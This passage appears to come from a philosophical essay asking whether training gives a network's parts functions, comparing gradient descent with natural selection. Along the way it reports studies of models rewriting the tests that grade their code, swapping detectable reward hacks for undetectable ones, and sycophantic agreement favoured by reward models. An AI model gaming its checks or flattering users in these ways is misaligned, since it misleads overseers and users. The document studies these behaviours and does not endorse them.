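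Yang, Zhang and colleagues come closest to this test in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). They trained a model on 500 factual questions, which it could usually answer with a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it could run Python code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as an instruction to put the final answer inside tags, to the factual questions only. They then added the cue to mathematics problems, which is like putting a large green ball in Sober's toy.

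| Training | Searches on problems with the cue | Without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in training | 3.9% | 2.4% | 51.2% |
| Cue on factual questions | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for unnecessary tool calls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

Comparison with the model trained without the cue shows that the habit of searching at the cue depended on its presence in training. The penalty removed the habit without lowering accuracy, so these searches were not helping with mathematics. Most likely, training selected for searching on factual questions, and the response to the cue was a by-product.

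Correlation alone does not determine what gets carried along. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the factual questions, these predicted the need for a search just as well as cues that suggested searching, but they raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2. The model's existing associations therefore affected which cues it learned to use.

If penalising a behaviour leads a model to replace it with another that earns the same reward, training was probably favouring the effect the two share. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties on detectable reward hacks led models to adopt undetectable ones.

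Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, here meaning agreement with false beliefs. If every agreeing answer scored 1.4 and every correcting answer 1.0, the penalty would be 0.4. They did not train a model with this penalty. Using it would require a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

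### Removing the reward and waiting

If reward keeps a trait common, the trait may fade once the reward stops. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models could rewrite the tests that graded their code. At first they often did, but their own solutions failed the new tests, so most attempts earned little and missed the reward that a correct solution could have earned. In all five seeds, both models then turned to solving the problems properly.

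A trait that has no disadvantage can last much longer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal, and another 96 had a second stage of 3 million more training steps, usually with a different goal. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which of the two it reached first.

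Agents still preferred the colour or shape of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal had neither. In these runs, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent that still preferred blue objects never encountered one, and the preference didn't hurt its performance. The preference could have been an adaptation in the first stage that persisted, so persistence doesn't show that a trait was a byproduct.

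The order of training mattered too. When the second goal was a cross like the first but in a new colour, agents valued that colour much less than when the shape was also new. The cross shape already led them to the goal, so training put less pressure on them to learn about colour. Reversing the two stages could therefore give an agent quite different preferences, even though it was rewarded for reaching the same two objects.

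A habit's decay after its reward is removed is also ambiguous, because further training can erode the habit for other reasons. A fair test would continue training two copies of the same checkpoint on the same tasks, keeping the reward for the trait in one and removing it in the other. If a chatbot kept agreeing with users without that reward, its deference might be left over from pretraining or from earlier rewards.

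### How this compares with experiments on animals

Biologists can alter one trait in living animals and see whether success changes, as Andersson did with feathers. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to change whether an answer agrees with the user and score it again. Shapira and colleagues did something similar by instructing a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt that contained a user's mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

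This is less precise than gluing on feathers, since an agreeing answer may also be warmer or shorter. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. That is evidence of selection for agreement itself, at least where the reward comes from human preferences.

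Biologists have more trouble measuring fitness than language model researchers do, since the latter can calculate how much an update changed the probability of any answer they sample. *The 'algebra of evolution'*, a study of body mass in wild birds, explains that predicting change across generations requires knowing each bird's lifetime fitness, and that selection acts on many traits in a varied environment. The study therefore examined a single episode of selection.

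Researchers can also return to the same checkpoint and train the model again with a different reward. Biologists can do something comparable with bacteria, but they can't rerun the history of a wild species. Retraining large models is expensive, though, and the tests so far are small. Soubki and colleagues' hint runs had 100 updates, and Kim and Choi's student models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and trained for 80 updates.

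Isolating a trait is often harder in a network than in a bird. Andersson could lengthen a bird's tail without changing how it digested food, but a penalty on agreement may also change how a chatbot interprets instructions, because the same parameters can serve both. A researcher who retrains the chatbot without the reward for agreement would therefore need to check that its other abilities developed as before.

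## Whether a function requires reproduction

An engineer whose chatbot flatters its users may want to know which part of it is broken. The attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion forward are obvious candidates. But a part malfunctions only if it fails to perform its function, and nobody designed these heads to perform one. Doctors and biologists describe hearts and wings as failing even though nobody designed those either. The dominant theory of biological function justifies this by saying that past selection gave these organs their functions, so we need to know whether training is enough like selection to give the parts of a network functions too.

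### Why functions depend on history

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Larry Wright defended a forerunner of the theory in 1973, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it over the next two decades. The philosopher Justin Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), lists three things that a theory of function should account for:

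- Functions differ from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function.
- Functions can explain why a trait exists. Biologists who say that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies often mean to explain why zebras have stripes.
- A trait can have a function that it is unable to perform, as a broken arm does.

Zebras have stripes today because stripes deterred flies in the past, and striped zebras left more offspring as a result. An effect seems to explain its own cause here, but it is the effect of past stripes that explains present ones. Noses did not spread by holding up glasses, so that is not their function. A broken arm keeps its function even though it has lost the ability to perform it, because it has the same evolutionary history as a healthy arm.

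Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, contrasts this with a weaker sense of "function", in which a structure's function is just an activity it makes possible. In that sense, a kneecap's function is to let the knee extend. If an accident crushes the kneecap, we can say it no longer does this, but not that it is malfunctioning.

A drawback of tying functions to history is that a useful new trait has no function at first. Lewens's lucky fox can fly from birth, but its wings don't yet have the function of flying, because no selection has favoured them. If a wing failed, that would not be a malfunction.

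### Retention instead of reproduction

Defenders of the theory have usually restricted functions to things that reproduce or get copied. Garson thinks this leaves out much of what happens in a brain. His main example comes from experiments that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published in 1963. In one layer of a cat's visual cortex, most neurons normally respond to both eyes. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most of them come to respond only to the other eye, even after the cover is removed. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps the normal proportion of neurons that respond to both. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that the connections, or synapses, from the two eyes compete, and that the active ones displace the inactive ones.

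Synapses have no offspring, so the traditional theory gives the winners no new function, at least not directly. Garson's generalised theory does. It says that a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to reproduce more, or to last longer, than its alternatives in a population. This amounts to five conditions, and a winning synapse in the kitten meets them all:

1. The trait does something. The synapse carries signals from the uncovered eye.
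2. What it does caused its success. A feature that merely accompanied success would not count, which is Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of.
3. Success meant multiplying faster or lasting longer than an alternative. The synapse stayed and others disappeared.
4. The alternatives belonged to the same population. The synapses were competing for the same neuron.
5. All of this has already happened, so a synapse that stops working tomorrow will still have its function.

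The third condition excludes some kinds of learning. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly activates another, regardless of what happens to other connections. Garson says that this strengthening can amplify existing functions but can't create new ones, because it involves no selection.

Learning by trial and error qualifies as a source of functions. Suppose a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one does, and so cries piercingly more often. Millikan counted such learning as a source of functions because later behaviours are copies of earlier ones. Garson's account requires only that the baby's disposition to cry piercingly outlast its disposition to cry softly, so it doesn't have to explain how a behaviour could reproduce.

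He argues that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory because it accounts for accidents, explanations and malfunctions should also accept the generalised version, which accounts for all three without requiring copying. This neuron responds only to the right eye because synapses from that eye carried signals. That explains the synapses by their effect, just as deterring flies explains a zebra's stripes.

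Millikan's theory offers another way to explain how a synapse could have a function. She distinguishes direct functions, which need copying, from derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. Natural selection presumably favoured the brain's ability to adjust its wiring to circumstances, and a particular synapse could derive a function from that ability. Brandon Conley, a critic of Garson's, prefers this solution. Garson finds it needlessly roundabout, but it is useful for thinking about machines because it allows a part to have a function because of how the process that made it came about.

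### Rocks that outlast other rocks

If a trait can have a function just because it helps something last longer, many nonliving things may have traits with functions. Waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, so hardness made some rocks outlast others. Yet few people would say that a rock's hardness has a function, or that a rock malfunctions when it crumbles.

Garson replied that the rocks are not a population. The members of a population affect each other's chances of surviving or reproducing, whereas one rock on a beach erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the others. Neander then raised the case of a pile of rocks, in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answered in 2017 that a real population is also well connected, and he proposed measuring this by dividing the number of pairs that affect each other by the number of possible pairs. Ten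 rocks stacked in a pyramid have 18 pairs in contact out of a possible 45, which gives 0.4. Synapses that compete for a single muscle fibre score close to 1, because when one succeeds, all the others fail.

Critics easily found cases in which rocks would score higher. Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall, and Conley a rock tumbler, in which every rock eventually hits every other. Schulte proposed requiring competition, in which one member harms another by doing what helps itself. This would exclude the rocks, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. Garson thought the requirement was still too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others by doing what helps itself, but isn't competing with them.

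Garson now requires that members of the same type affect each other's prospects through a common resource. Each member's use of the resource must make it easier or harder for the others to use. Mice that race for a food pellet meet this requirement, as do animals that cooperate to reach water. Rocks in a tumbler do not, because they have no common resource.

The new requirement excludes the rocks, but it may also exclude some clear cases of natural selection. In Lewontin's broth, the faster-dividing strain of bacteria becomes more common without affecting the other. Pierrick Bourrat raised this case against Garson, objecting that Garson had picked one of several definitions of a population that biologists use. Garson replies that functions are supposed to be facts about the world. If a population were whatever lives within some boundary, an investigator could change a trait's function by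 redrawing the boundary, whereas causal interactions don't depend on the investigator. This is a good reason to define populations by interactions rather than boundaries, but it doesn't explain why fast division in the broth shouldn't gain a function.

### Selection by persistence and the case of Gaia

The idea of selection without reproduction has even been applied to the whole planet. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that the Earth and its living things form a self-regulating system, which they called Gaia. *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat 2023) explains that the sun's output has risen by 30 to 70% since life began, yet the Earth has stayed at temperatures life can tolerate. Lovelock and Margulis thought it would be miraculous if the mechanisms behind this had arisen by chance. But natural selection seems unable to explain them either, because there is only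 one Earth and it has no offspring.

Bourrat answers the objection that there is only one Earth by looking at the planet's parts. In the Daisyworld model, a planet has white daisies, which reflect sunlight, and black ones, which absorb it and warm their surroundings. When the planet gets too hot, white daisies do better and cool it, and when it gets too cold, black ones do better and warm it. The planet's temperature stays steady even though selection acts only on the daisies.

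Bourrat answers the objection about offspring by drawing on philosophers and biologists, including Frédéric Bouchard and Ford Doolittle, who hold that things can evolve by natural selection if some merely persist longer than others. He adds that this can build complex structures only if the survivors grow to replace what disappears. If half of 1,000 things disappeared in each round and nothing replaced them, only about one would be left after ten rounds, and selection could not continue.

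Much like the planet, a network in training is a single thing that persists without reproducing, and any competition takes place among its parts. In the Price equation, a change in a single network therefore falls outside the selection term. Bourrat shows that such a change at one level may be due to selection among parts at the level below, and he treats the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of convenience. Garson can't accept that, because he wants functions to be independent of how anyone chooses to describe the system. He also doubts that whole ecosystems form populations, which would make them poor candidates for Gaia's competing parts.

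### Dretske on what learning recruits

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave an account of learning that relies on information and doesn't require a population. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on. A state of its brain already occurs when the light is on and not otherwise, so the state indicates the light, as smoke indicates fire. At first the state doesn't affect pressing, but learning gives it control over pressing because the state indicates the light. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state, which now has the function of indicating the light. If the state later occurs when the light is off, it misrepresents the rat's surroundings.

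Garson complains that Dretske never clearly defined recruitment or said what mechanism might bring it about, and he offers competition among synapses as one. Gradient descent is another, and it shows that recruitment doesn't need competition. Suppose a network has to report whether a picture contains a cat, with a target *t* of 1 for yes and −1 for no. An internal unit *s* also takes the value 1 or −1, and it matches the target in 90% of pictures. The network's output is *ws*, where *w* is the strength of the connection from the unit, and the error is the average of (*ws* − *t*)². If *w* starts at 0, the slope is

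−2 × average of *st* = −2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −1.6

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises *w* to 0.16, and further updates move it towards 0.8. If the unit had matched the target only half the time, the slope would have been zero and *w* would have stayed at 0. The unit gains control of the output because it indicates cats, and the more reliably it indicates them, the more control it gains. In a deeper network, gradient descent would also adjust the unit itself to make it a better indicator, which goes further than recruiting an existing state.

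Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's criteria for agency to trained systems. Systems that learn from correct answers and systems that learn from rewards both meet these criteria, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But Butlin thinks only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to and can therefore produce a system that uses its present outputs to improve its later inputs. The unit in the cat detector, for example, has a function by Dretske's standard, but its output for one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

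### What a language model's states are for

Philosophers mostly ask about the functions of networks because they want to know whether the networks represent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories that explain representation by function usually define an item's function as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On such a theory, a pattern of activity in a frog's brain represents flies if such patterns helped the frog's ancestors by carrying information about flies.

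Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models can meet the same standard even though they learn only from text. A model's states would have to carry information about the world, and a history of selection or learning would have to give them the function of carrying it. The text carries information about the world indirectly, because people who live in the world write it. To meet the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training after the text-prediction stage. If that training rewards accurate answers, a state that tracks the facts persists because it tracks them.

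In a 2026 post about the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces' positions, because that information helps it predict the next move. The post also describes the required history as one in which carrying the information helped the system persist or reproduce. Gradient descent doesn't fit that description well, because it never discards a network for making errors. The information affects how strong the state becomes, but not whether the network survives.

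Other philosophers accept that training gives states a function but disagree about what the function is. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, concludes that the lists of numbers that stand for words in some networks describe the contexts in which those words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) similarly argues that the states of pretrained language models represent which words occur together. It argues that later training redirects those states towards what people believe rather than towards the world. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), likewise objects that the models' connection to the world comes from human raters.

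This is the problem of Sober's toy again. If raters reward "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, the answer is both true and what they believe, so the reward can't show whether training favoured truth or agreement with the raters. If they mistakenly reward "Sydney", the successful state tracks their belief. The objection is therefore strong for chatbots trained on people's preferences. It is weaker for a model rewarded only when its programs run correctly, because that reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

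*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) sets training history aside. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a part's function is its contribution to this. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded it for predicting words. A part can have a function even if nobody understands how it contributes. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates inside it. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but on this view the minerals' function was still to form them.

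These deployment functions suit engineers, who usually want to know whether a part helps with the model's present job. But they change easily. If the company had the same chatbot play a flatterer, the heads that carry the user's opinion forward could gain a function without any change in their weights. Deployment functions also depend on what people want from the system, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière were looking for a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on human interpreters.

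### Whether one network contains a population

A whole network trained by gradient descent does not meet Garson's population requirement, because it is the only member. The neighbouring settings that the gradient seems to compare never exist, and successive checkpoints don't compete for anything. The connection in the cat detector doesn't meet the requirement either, because, like a connection under Hebb's rule, it grew stronger without displacing a rival.

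Circuits within the network come closer to meeting Garson's latest definition, which requires competitors to draw on a shared resource. The memorising circuit that Musat and colleagues studied slowed the competing circuit by correcting most of the error first. Both circuits depend on the remaining error, much as competing organisms depend on the same food supply.

A trait that wins a competition for a common resource still doesn't gain a function unless it won because of what it does. In the networks that Ding and colleagues trained to add, the circles that survived tended to be those that started out strongest. All of them could help with the addition, so helping doesn't explain why some survived and others didn't. The kitten's winning synapses, by contrast, won because they were active. A circle might still gain a function by outlasting patterns that were useless for addition, if those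 patterns were in the same competition. Researchers would have to establish that for each circuit, and they partly decide where one circuit ends and another begins. This is awkward for a theory on which functions are supposed to be independent of the investigator.

On Garson's theory, therefore, some parts of a trained network have functions and others that work equally well do not. Two networks could even end up with identical weights, and a connection would have a function only in the one where it had beaten a rival during training. That is hard to accept, because the lone connection in the cat detector does everything Garson wants from a function. We can explain its strength by what the unit indicates. We can distinguish this from a lucky accident, since the connection would not have strengthened if the unit had matched the target only half the time. And if the unit later fires at a picture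 of a dog, we can call that an error. Garson's argument against requiring copying seems to count against requiring rivals too.

Garson could answer that if his theory didn't require rivals, it would again give functions to rocks on a beach, or that it covers living things and not artifacts. But the theory may be able to exclude rocks without requiring rivals. Gradient descent measures the result of what a connection does and changes the connection accordingly, and nothing on the beach does that to a rock. Some philosophers accept functions that arise from the right kind of feedback without selection, though Garson rejects their theories.

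If he is right to insist on a population, many parts of a network have effects but get no functions from training, so they can malfunction only by the standards of the people who built or use the network. If feedback is enough, training does supply a standard, though it may differ from the engineer's. Where raters rewarded agreement and so strengthened the attention heads that carry the user's opinion forward, those heads are doing what training favoured them for whenever the chatbot flatters someone. The chatbot may then be failing at the job its owners gave it even though no part is malfunctioning by the standard that training set.
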